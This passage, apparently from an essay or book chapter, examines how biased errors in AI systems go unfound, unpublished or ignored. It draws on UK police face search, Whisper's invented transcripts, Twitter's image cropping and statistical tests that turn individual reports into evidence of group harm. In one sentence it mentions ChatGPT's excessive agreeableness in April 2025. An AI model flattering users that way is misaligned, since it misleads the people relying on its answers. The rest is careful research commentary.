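Most of the cards on Hugging Face come from small developers, but companies whose models reach hundreds of millions of people also leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among the best-known companies, Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14.

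The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare their own reports, so Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its models' energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

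The companies disclosed a wide range of tests of their models' abilities and risks, but outsiders could rarely repeat those tests. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

None of the 100 indicators, as the index defines them, requires a company to publish error rates for different groups of people, so even a perfect score would not guarantee any information about differential error. A company earns a point for testing for risks before release and publishing the results, but those risks need not include bias. The seven indicators on impact cover who uses the model and whether the company has assessed its benefits. Those on monitoring after release cover security incidents and misuse, and a speech recogniser that mistranscribes people with a certain accent is an example of neither. Such an error could appear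 only under "feedback mechanisms", for which a company must provide a way to submit feedback and summarise the main categories of what it receives.

This is not a fault, because the index measures openness in general. But a buyer should not rely on a company's transparency score to judge whether its model works equally well for everyone.

### Errors that nobody had found

Model documentation can omit an error because nobody has found it or because the people who know about it have not published it. Deployers can also fail to act on an error that is documented. These failures call for different remedies, but outsiders often struggle to tell the first two apart because an empty section looks the same in both cases.

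Jigsaw seems not to have known about the error in the first version of Perspective, its comment-rating service, because it had not yet run the test with identity terms. The vendor of the care-management algorithm is a less clear case. It had the data to compare its scores with patients' health, but nothing public suggests that it did so before the researchers contacted it.

In both cases, requiring developers to list the tests they have not run might have helped. A buyer who notices a gap, such as the missing skin-type results on the smile detector's card, can ask for the test or run it. But such a list can cover only the characteristics that somebody has thought of.

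### Errors that were known but unpublished: police face search in the UK

British police have been able to search for faces in the Police National Database since 2013. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which the ministry published on 4 December with the results of an independent test.

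People whose custody photographs are in the database are most at risk from an error. If the person in the security footage is not among them, any photograph the software returns shows somebody else, who may then become a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

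| Threshold | Person found, when in the database | False match, everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

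At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one wrong person in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, about a hundred times the rate for white women. For Asian people as a whole, the rate was 4.0%. The exact ratio is unreliable because the volunteers included only 60 Black women and false matches for white people were very rare, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, so the gap disappeared, but the software failed to find about 8% of the people it should have found.

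The laboratory also estimated which groups would appear as the top false match if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would account for 9% of these false matches, although they made up 1% of arrests in the laboratory's data. White men, who made up 69% of arrests, would account for 29%. The real proportions will differ because the police database does not contain equal numbers from each group.

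The Home Office reported in its *Summary* that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police use. It did not give the rate of false matches, and said only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. The full report, published the same day, gives the rates for different thresholds, but readers could not tell which applied because the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold police use. On the test photographs, a success rate of over 99% corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false match rates differ widely between groups.

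The government had known for some time that the facial recognition technology was biased. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the history from internal police documents and earlier test results.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the search software |
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups |
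| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions the independent test |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn that the software is biased; their council orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The council reverses the order after forces complain |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the test |

The forces complained because the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They described this as the loss of a once effective tactic, but a possible match may be wrong. In the laboratory's test, when the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of people found fell only from 99% to 92%. If the police made a change of similar size, the much steeper fall in practice probably means either that many of the lost matches were false, or that pictures from real investigations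 are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that the software gives even correct matches low scores. Police could find out which by checking a sample of the lost matches, but neither the published report nor the documents that the two journalists describe mention such a check.

Nobody has shown that the bias led to a wrongful arrest, and forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025. Two people are supposed to review every match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested the software without these checks. But forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and no one knows how many innocent people the police have questioned as a result.

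The secrecy also affected those who oversee the police. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, complained that the ICO had only just learned of the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Two elected police commissioners said in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". In November 2026 the government announced it would create an independent watchdog for such technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

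More careful documentation by the software's provider, Cognitec, might have helped a little. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group for whom the software performed worst, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version. Documentation of the newest version would therefore have understated the error rate of the version the police were using. But the main failure was the deployer's, because it had its own test results and withheld them. A duty to publish such results promptly would have made the error public at least a year earlier, without anyone having to complain.

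### Warnings that did not change how people used a system: Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download, in September 2022 with an unusually frank model card. In the card, OpenAI warned that transcripts might contain words nobody had spoken, and that accuracy differed between accents and dialects and might also differ with a speaker's gender, race or age. It recommended against using the model in high-risk settings such as decision-making.

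Hospitals used Whisper anyway. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe medical consultations. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. The tool deleted the original recordings, so doctors could not check a transcript against the audio.

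*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text, using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or made false claims about people. Whisper invented text more often when a speaker left longer silences, as many people with aphasia do.

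Not everyone ignored the card. Nabla knew of the problem, and the card did not list medicine among the uses that OpenAI advised against. A hospital that read the card would have learned that Whisper sometimes invents text, but not how often, or that patients who pause a lot are at greater risk. Koenecke and colleagues discovered these details, which might have made a hospital hesitate, only after release.

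Clear instructions can fail too. British police guidance has long stated that a face match is only a lead, and forces reissued it after the laboratory's test. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know about the guidance, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. It also found that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The risk and the rule meant to contain it were both public by then, but nobody had made sure that each officer knew the rule and followed it.

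### Helping people choose a model

Defenders of model cards can reply that critics often expect too much of them. Liang and colleagues compare a card to a nutrition label and say its purpose is to help people make informed decisions. A label lists the sugar in a biscuit but does not predict who will develop diabetes. Similarly, a developer can describe what a voice model does without foreseeing every fraud a criminal might commit with it.

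This is a good answer to the comparison with recorded incidents, because malicious use depends on what other people decide to do, and a card listing every conceivable crime would be too long for anyone to read. But it doesn't adequately explain the lack of results by group. An employer choosing between two speech recognisers needs to know how accurately each one transcribes its staff's speech, and Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to provide this kind of information.

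Cards seem to influence which models people choose. In an experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time is a weak reason to leave one blank, though measuring error rates for each group would take far longer. The experiment could not show whether people made better choices. Downloads may have risen because users found suitable models, or only because a long card makes a model look more trustworthy.

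The reply also assumes that whoever makes the choice bears the consequences, as someone who buys biscuits usually does. In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs knew that their software was biased and that a higher threshold would greatly reduce the problem, so they were about as well informed as a deployer can be. A month later they went back to the lower threshold, and the people in the 19 million custody photographs had no say.

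## How affected people notice that a system is failing them

The people affected by an error may be the first to reveal it if the provider has not found it, or if the deployer has found it and kept quiet. They usually have no access to the model and no collection of test cases, but they still notice some errors within days because anyone can see what the system does and try it again. Other errors continue for years without the people they harm suspecting them.

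### Everyday algorithm auditing

In an algorithm audit, someone tests a system from outside by giving it many inputs and drawing conclusions from the outputs. Most auditors are researchers or journalists. In 2021 Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues proposed the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for ordinary users doing something similar while using a product. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) uses their account of how such an audit unfolds. Someone notices odd behaviour and reports it, usually on social media. The report spreads, and other people try the same thing, propose explanations and test them. Pressure builds on the company or a regulator to act. Real audits rarely follow this order exactly, and some never reach the last step.

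### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter (now X) began automatically cropping photos to fit the previews in users' timelines. The software predicted how strongly each point in a photo would draw the eye (its saliency) and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter. The preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin, even when he swapped the two sides. Other users then put Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell in one tall image, separated by so much blank space that the preview could fit only one face. It showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom.

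Users also considered explanations other than race. One thought the software was responding to the contrast between facial features and the surrounding skin. Another wondered whether smiles or glasses mattered, and suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to see whether the result changed. Swapping the positions controls for a preference for the top of the picture, and changing only the skin colour separates its effect from that of the other differences between the two men.

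But one pair of photographs is little evidence of how software treats a whole group. Repeating the test with the same two faces adds no evidence, because the software gives the same picture the same scores every time. Even software with no racial bias would crop to the white face in about half of all such pairs. One user therefore tested 92 pairs from a research collection of faces, and the crop landed on the Black person more often. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this test was also inconclusive.

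Twitter disclosed in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the crop for bias before launch. For each pair of groups, such as white and Black people or men and women, it had combined two faces in one image 200 times and recorded which face scored higher. It found no bias. It did not publish the test, and later called that an oversight. The test was also too small to reliably detect a modest bias. If the crop favoured white faces in 54% of pairs, a test with 200 pairs would miss the difference about four times in five.

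Twitter then ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra used photographs of celebrities whose race and gender were on public record, drawing 10,000 random pairs of photographs for each comparison between two groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported how far each result was from an even split.

| People in the picture | Group that the crop favoured | Share of pairs |
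|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | Women | 58% |
| A white person and a Black person | White people | 54% |
| A white woman and a Black woman | White women | 57% |
| A white man and a Black man | White men | 52% |

Madland had correctly suspected the direction of the gap, but it was much smaller than the posts implied. It looked larger because the software cropped around a single point, so a face that scored slightly lower than its neighbour disappeared entirely from the preview for everyone who saw the post. Yee and colleagues call this effect "argmax bias".

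The researchers' margin of error for comparisons between subgroups was about one percentage point, but that covers only the random pairing of these photographs, which included just 213 white women. A different set of photographs could change the results. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of in pairs, the racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men. Their tentative explanation is contrast, since light skin stands out against dark backgrounds and most of the photographs had them. The user with the 92 pairs had placed the faces on a white background, so that result may well have been correct for those pictures.

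In May 2021 Twitter announced that it now showed photographs of standard proportions in full and gave users an accurate preview before they posted. It had decided to let people choose how to crop their own pictures rather than try to bring every figure in the table closer to 50%. Users had also complained about not having that choice, and an even split between groups would not have given it to them.

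### Evidence and attention

Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people, 94% of whom posted only once. They sorted the tweets by what each contributed, using a program that agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. They did the same for other cases, including Portrait AI and the Apple Card.

Users of Portrait AI, a phone app that redraws photographs in the style of European paintings, began noticing in May 2020 that it turned people of colour white. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, complained that his credit limit on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns.

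| | Twitter cropping | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Tweets on the busiest day | 3,378 | 102 | 595 |
| Share that offered evidence | 10% | 73% | 4% |
| Share that mainly expressed emotion | 69% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Share that passed on news or information | 5% | 18% | 85% |
| Response | Twitter stopped most automatic cropping | The developer added an apology to the app's description | New York's financial regulator opened an investigation |

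Users posted about as many tweets with evidence against Portrait AI (roughly 1,040) as against Twitter's cropping (roughly 1,100). The main difference was that the cropping also drew about 7,800 tweets with emotional reactions. Portrait AI attracted few news articles and no celebrities. Its developer apologised to people of colour for having trained the app mostly on portraits of Europeans and promised a fix, but the fault remained when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. By contrast, the regulator announced its investigation of the Apple Card two days after Hansson's complaint.

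Li and colleagues conclude that short, angry posts can matter as much as careful tests. This is plausible, but they chose cases that were already prominent, and many Portrait AI users were only sharing their pictures. Companies also differ in how much they have to lose. Twitter faced criticism of its own product on its own platform, while Portrait AI appears to have had a single developer.

### What users find that experts had missed

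Twitter had thought of the right groups before launch but tested too few pairs. Users can be even more useful when the developer has not thought of the problem at all. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) examines how users find such problems. Its 23 participants looked for harmful bias in Google's image search while thinking aloud, then kept a two-week diary of anything similar they met online. They submitted 160 reports, 74 about something they had come across in ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searches.

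Participants tended to notice problems related to their own experiences or those of people they knew. A plus-size participant noticed the narrow range of body sizes in the image results for "group of people", and an Indian participant saw that the pictures of weddings did not resemble weddings in India. The researchers had chosen the wedding search because they already knew of biases in its results, but several participants pointed out another, the lack of disabled people. Eleven participants referred to their own identity and eleven to people they knew. One participant, whose partner was Black, objected that a search for "thug" returned mostly Black men.

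Google's design also helped, because a grid of many pictures makes it easy to see that most of them are alike. Fourteen participants made comparisons, for example by searching for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood". Users have much less to compare when a chatbot gives each of them one answer at a time.

The 160 reports do not measure how often people notice bias unprompted, because DeVos and colleagues told participants what to look for and paid them $5 per report, up to $30. The people who volunteered were probably also more interested in the subject than most. Twice as many women as men took part, and nobody who applied described themselves as very conservative.

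Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tested whether people without technical training could examine a whole system rather than collect examples. They gave 17 participants a tool for auditing Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-rating service. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the procedure. Each participant rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool used these ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger collection, then showed where Perspective's scores differed. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

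Participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. Perspective's toxicity scores were too low for veiled hate, in which a writer stigmatises a group without openly insulting it, and too high for former slurs that members of the insulted group now use for themselves. The earlier tests, which inserted identity terms into template sentences, were unlikely to reveal either fault, because both depend on who is speaking and what a community understands by a word. A prediction based on 20 ratings can be wrong, so a difference between the tool's prediction and Perspective's score is only a reason to read the comment.

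The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. More user testing would not resolve this disagreement, so Jigsaw would have to choose a policy and defend it.

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had involved users in testing. The practitioners valued users for noticing things their own teams had missed, but struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience. They also warned against deciding by majority vote. If ten people test a speech recogniser and only one has the accent it mishears, nine will report that it works well, and a company that goes by the majority will disregard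 the only report of the error.

### Mistaken suspicions

Users are sometimes wrong, which is the main objection to relying on them. As well as previews showing the racial gap, Twitter users had posted some that favoured men over women and others that focused on a woman's chest or legs. In the company's tests, however, the crop favoured women over men. To check whether it focused on women's bodies, Yee and colleagues examined 100 pictures of men and 100 of women. In about three of every hundred, the crop was centred on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. A sample of 100 cannot rule out a rate as high as 8%, but the results don't support the complaint. The previews that users posted were real but unrepresentative, because people seldom post ones that look normal.

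About a year and a half after the first post complaining about the Apple Card, the New York regulator reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Some critics considered the regulator's methods too weak to settle the question. Hansson's comparison was weaker than it looked, because spouses who file taxes together can have very different credit histories.

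DeVos and colleagues saw similar mistakes. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a biased result, found little evidence of one, and still concluded that they had been right. Others missed a bias that the rest saw. One thought the pictures for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw no variety in skin tone. Seven participants took search results as evidence of what the world is like. One of them saw mostly women in the results for an occupation and guessed that it must be "a predominantly women's field". People who learn what is normal from a system will find it hard to notice that its results are skewed.

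Neither experiment measured how many of the participants' suspicions were correct, so there is no reliable estimate of how often users are right. In the diary study, participants blamed an algorithm and described a harm in 77 of the 160 reports, but this shows only what they believed. A suspicion is best treated as a reason to run a test. Twitter could test its users' suspicions about race and gender with public photographs and some computing time, much better than the users could have from their own timelines.

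### The arrest of Robert Williams

People can be certain that a system has made a mistake without knowing whether the mistake is systematic. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The New York Times reported in June that the state police had run a blurred image from the shop's security camera through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photograph.

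Detectives showed Williams the picture of the thief. He held it up beside his face and said it was not him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The police still held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors did not drop the case until two weeks after his arrest.

Williams could recognise the error without statistics because he knew he had not stolen any watches. But he learned that software was involved only because a detective mentioned it. He also could not tell how often it made such mistakes, or whether it made them more often for Black people. The British tests showed that the answer depends partly on the threshold, which the public usually does not know. If the officers had investigated and discarded the lead before arresting him, he would probably never have heard of the match.

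### Why a rejected applicant learns so little

A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, because suitable people receive rejections all the time. Suppose employers normally turn down 95% of suitable applicants, but a biased screening program raises this to 98% for members of one group. If p is the share rejected, each rejection changes the odds that the program is biased by the ratio of the two rates:

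new odds of bias = old odds × (p if biased ÷ p if unbiased)

For one rejection, the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, so the applicant has learned almost nothing. After 20 rejections from employers that all use the program, it is the unrounded ratio raised to the 20th power, or about 1.9. An applicant who first put the chance of bias at 25% should now put it at 38%.

An employer with 1,000 suitable applicants from each of two groups would see that 50 from one group got through and only 20 from the other. That gap is much too wide to be chance, and an employer that recorded each applicant's group could find it in an afternoon. The applicants can't see these records and may not know that a program was involved.

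### What noticing requires

To notice a systematic error, people need to know that a system was used, see what it produced, and have something to compare the result with. For anyone else to learn of the error, those who notice it must be able to speak about it without risking too much. The cases so far differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Affected person | Knows that a system was used | Sees the output | Has a comparison | Can afford to speak |
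|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter user | Yes | Yes | Yes, by uploading other pictures | Usually |
| Apple Card holder | Yes | Yes, the credit limit | Perhaps a spouse or friend | Usually |
| Robert Williams | Only because a detective mentioned it | Yes, during questioning | His own face, but no other searches | With difficulty while facing charges |
| Rejected job applicant | Often not | Only the refusal | Rarely | Perhaps not, while still looking for work |
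| Patient whom the care-management algorithm scored too low | Almost certainly not | No | No | The question never arises |

Black patients with low scores in the care-management study were never offered extra help. They had no reason to complain about the algorithm, because nobody had refused them anything they had asked for. In cases like theirs, only someone with access to many patients' records can find the error.

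Speaking up is also riskier for some people than for others. A Twitter user who posts a strange preview risks very little. An employee who thinks an automated rating is unfair may have to challenge the manager who relies on it, and someone on benefits may depend on the agency whose software they want to criticise. The people with the most at stake may therefore be the least likely to speak publicly.

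### Which failures spread on social media

A person who speaks up needs others to respond, and on social media this is much more likely for some errors than for others. Dai and colleagues observe that the problems that come to light this way are the ones suited to going viral. Complaints about ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness spread easily in April 2025 because almost any user could produce an example, and many examples were funny or shocking. An error that affects a small group, or that a screenshot can't show, is far less likely to spread.

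The fewer users an error affects, the harder it is for them to find others who have encountered it. In the cases that Li and colleagues studied, the ordinary participants had about 100 to 260 followers on average. Suppose someone with 200 followers, all of whom use the same product, posts about an error. If it affects 30% of users, about 60 of the followers will have encountered it too. If it affects one user in 1,000, the chance that at least one follower has encountered it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Most people who report such a rare error won't hear from anyone who had the same experience, and may decide that they were just unlucky.

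In practice, some small groups have better odds of noticing a failure, because people often follow others like themselves. Speakers of a dialect that a speech recogniser transcribes incorrectly probably know one another and can compare results.

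## How individual reports become evidence of a pattern

Someone who experiences a rare error may never find anyone else who has, but an organisation that collects reports from everyone a system serves can compare the reports. Suppose 100 people complain that a lender wrongly refused them a loan, and 24 of them belong to a group that makes up 10% of applicants. Either the lender wrongly refuses the group's members more often, or they complain more readily. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out when such figures are evidence that a system makes more errors for one group, and tried their method on vaccine and mortgage data.

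### Shares of reports and shares of applicants

The method requires individual reports about one specific system, with enough information about each person to place them in groups by characteristics such as age, sex and race. The groups can overlap, so a report from a 60-year-old Black woman counts towards women, Black people, people over 50 and every combination of these. The administrator, meaning whoever collects the reports, must also know what share of the population served belongs to each group. The basic measure is:

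over-representation = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of the population served

In the loan example, the ratio is 24% ÷ 10% = 2.4. The administrator can calculate it without knowing how many people the lender wrongly refused, which is usually unknown. The measure suits small groups better than large ones, because a group that makes up half the population cannot exceed 2, even if every report comes from its members.

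### From over-representation to relative risk

What matters is the group's relative risk, which is the share of its members that the system harms divided by the share it harms in the whole population. To connect this with reports, Dai and colleagues define another quantity:

report-to-incidence ratio = share of people who report ÷ share of people harmed

If a lender wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and 1% of applicants report, the ratio is 0.2. It can exceed 1, because people may also report when the lender was right to refuse them. Writing the ratio for the group and for everyone, and dividing one by the other, gives:

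relative risk = over-representation ÷ (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall report-to-incidence ratio)

The administrator rarely knows the figure in brackets but may be willing to assume that it is no higher than some number b. If the group's over-representation is at least β, it follows that:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

A group with an over-representation of 2.4 that over-reports by a factor of at most 1.5 therefore has a relative risk of at least 1.6. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed limit on over-reporting. In each row, a lender has 10,000 applicants, wrongly refuses 500 of them and is the subject of 100 reports. The group has 1,000 members.

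| What is true of the group | Members wrongly refused | Reports from members | Report-to-incidence ratio, compared with the average | Over-representation | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed more often, reports more readily | 80 | 24 | 1.5 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Harmed twice as often, reports half as readily | 100 | 10 | 0.5 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmed as often as anyone, reports much more readily | 50 | 24 | 2.4 times | 2.4 | 1.0 |

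The group that suffers most has an over-representation of only 1, because its reluctance to report exactly cancels its greater risk. A figure of 1 is therefore never evidence that a system treats a group fairly. In the last row, the group suffers no extra harm but produces the same 24 reports as in the first row, because its members report more readily. An administrator who cannot rule this out cannot conclude from a figure of 2.4 that the system harms the group more.

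Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the share of a group that the system harms, without comparing it with anyone else:

share of group harmed ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

Here t is how often harmed members report and f is how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the overall reporting rate. If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, the system harms at least half the group. If f equals β, the lower bound falls to zero, because unfounded reports could account for the whole excess.

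### Why repeated testing needs a stricter threshold

Both bounds assume that the over-representation is real, but 24 reports out of 100 could partly be luck. The 95% interval for the group's share of reports runs from about 17% to 33%, so its over-representation could be as low as 1.7, which would lower the guaranteed relative risk from 1.6 to 1.1. More reports would narrow the interval. But waiting for a fixed number of them leaves people exposed to the error, so an administrator will prefer to test again after each report.

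Ordinary significance tests do not allow an administrator to keep testing as reports accumulate. A test's 5% risk of a false alarm applies only if the administrator runs it once. With ten evenly spaced tests of the same growing collection, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and someone who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get one eventually. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions a study whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had looked at the data during the study. The paper recommends methods that allow researchers to check the data repeatedly, instead of asking them not to.

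Testing many groups further raises the risk of false alarms, as it does before release. Dai and colleagues use a standard correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups and an overall risk of 10%, the test for each group can have a risk of at most about 0.34%.

### Betting on the next report

The test that performed best overall works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the group's over-representation is at most β. In the loan example with β at 1.5, the claim is that the group supplies at most 15% of reports. After each report, the gambler's pot changes as follows:

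new pot = old pot × (1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of the population))

The value of x is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 if not. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the report. With a stake of 0.7, the pot grows by 59.5% when a member of the group reports and shrinks by 10.5% when anyone else does.

If the group really supplies 15% of reports, these gains and losses balance, and the gambler cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the pot ever reaches £10 to one in ten, however long the betting goes on. The administrator can therefore check the pot after every report and sound an alarm if it reaches £10, with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm. With 29 groups, a group's pot must reach £290 before the alarm sounds to keep the overall risk at 10%.

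If 24 of the first 100 reports come from the group, £1 becomes about £16, which would be enough if the administrator were testing only this group. If reports kept arriving in the same proportions, the pot would pass the £290 required for 29 groups after about 204 reports, and the £1,150 required for 115 groups after about 254. Testing four times as many groups takes only about a quarter more reports because a winning pot grows exponentially. If only 15 of the first 100 reports come from the group, the pot shrinks to about 9p.

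In practice the best stake depends on the group's true share of reports, which nobody knows at the start. The algorithm begins with no stake and adjusts it after each report, so it takes somewhat longer than these figures suggest.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with a test that simply counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold:

threshold after n reports = n × β × group's share of the population + C × √(2.07 × n × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ n)² ÷ accepted risk))

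The first part is the largest number of reports the administrator would expect if nothing were wrong, and the second allows for chance and repeated testing. A strict version sets C at 0.5, which guarantees the false alarm rate for any number of reports. In the loan example with 29 groups, the strict version needs about 700 reports. An approximate version uses a smaller C for small groups and is much faster, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports.

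### The trial on vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on a known case. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors had described individual cases in early 2021, but studies confirmed only later which group was most affected. The researchers ran their tests on myocarditis reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database, in the order the reports had arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. They set β at 2, which allowed for unfounded reports from any group at up to twice the overall reporting rate.

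| Test | Men aged 18 to 29, β = 2 | Men aged 18 to 29, β = 3 | Boys and men aged 12 to 17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Counting, strict | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
| Counting, approximate | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |

All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. They flagged the younger group later, partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. To see how much the results depended on the order of the reports, Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times. The betting test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffled sequences, and the strict counting test did so in about 20.

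These results are impressive for so few reports, but the researchers knew to look for myocarditis and selected reports of it. Someone monitoring the database in January 2021 would have had hundreds of possible side effects to consider. The betting test could still have worked. Testing 1,000 side effects in each of the 29 groups would raise the required pot from £290 to £290,000, which takes only about 2.2 times as many reports of each side effect.

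The population shares were also estimates. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied one by the other. This assumes that the mix of men and women was the same at every age. VAERS also cannot establish what caused an illness. According to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*, it accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine was responsible, although experts review the serious ones. Regulators could have used an alarm from the test to decide which patients to study.

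### The trial on mortgage denials

The second trial used decisions closer to those that AI systems make. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took public data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They formed 115 groups based on race, sex and age, leaving out any with less than 0.1% of applicants.

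Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated the reports. In one version, every refused applicant reported. In another, the applicants with the healthiest finances reported 90% of the time and those with the weakest finances 10%. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings.

| β | Reports before first alarm, if all refused applicants report | True relative risk of the group flagged | Reports before first alarm, if healthier finances mean more reporting | True relative risk of the group flagged |
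|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1.72 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 1.75 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 | 16,425 (99 of 100 runs) | 1.98 |

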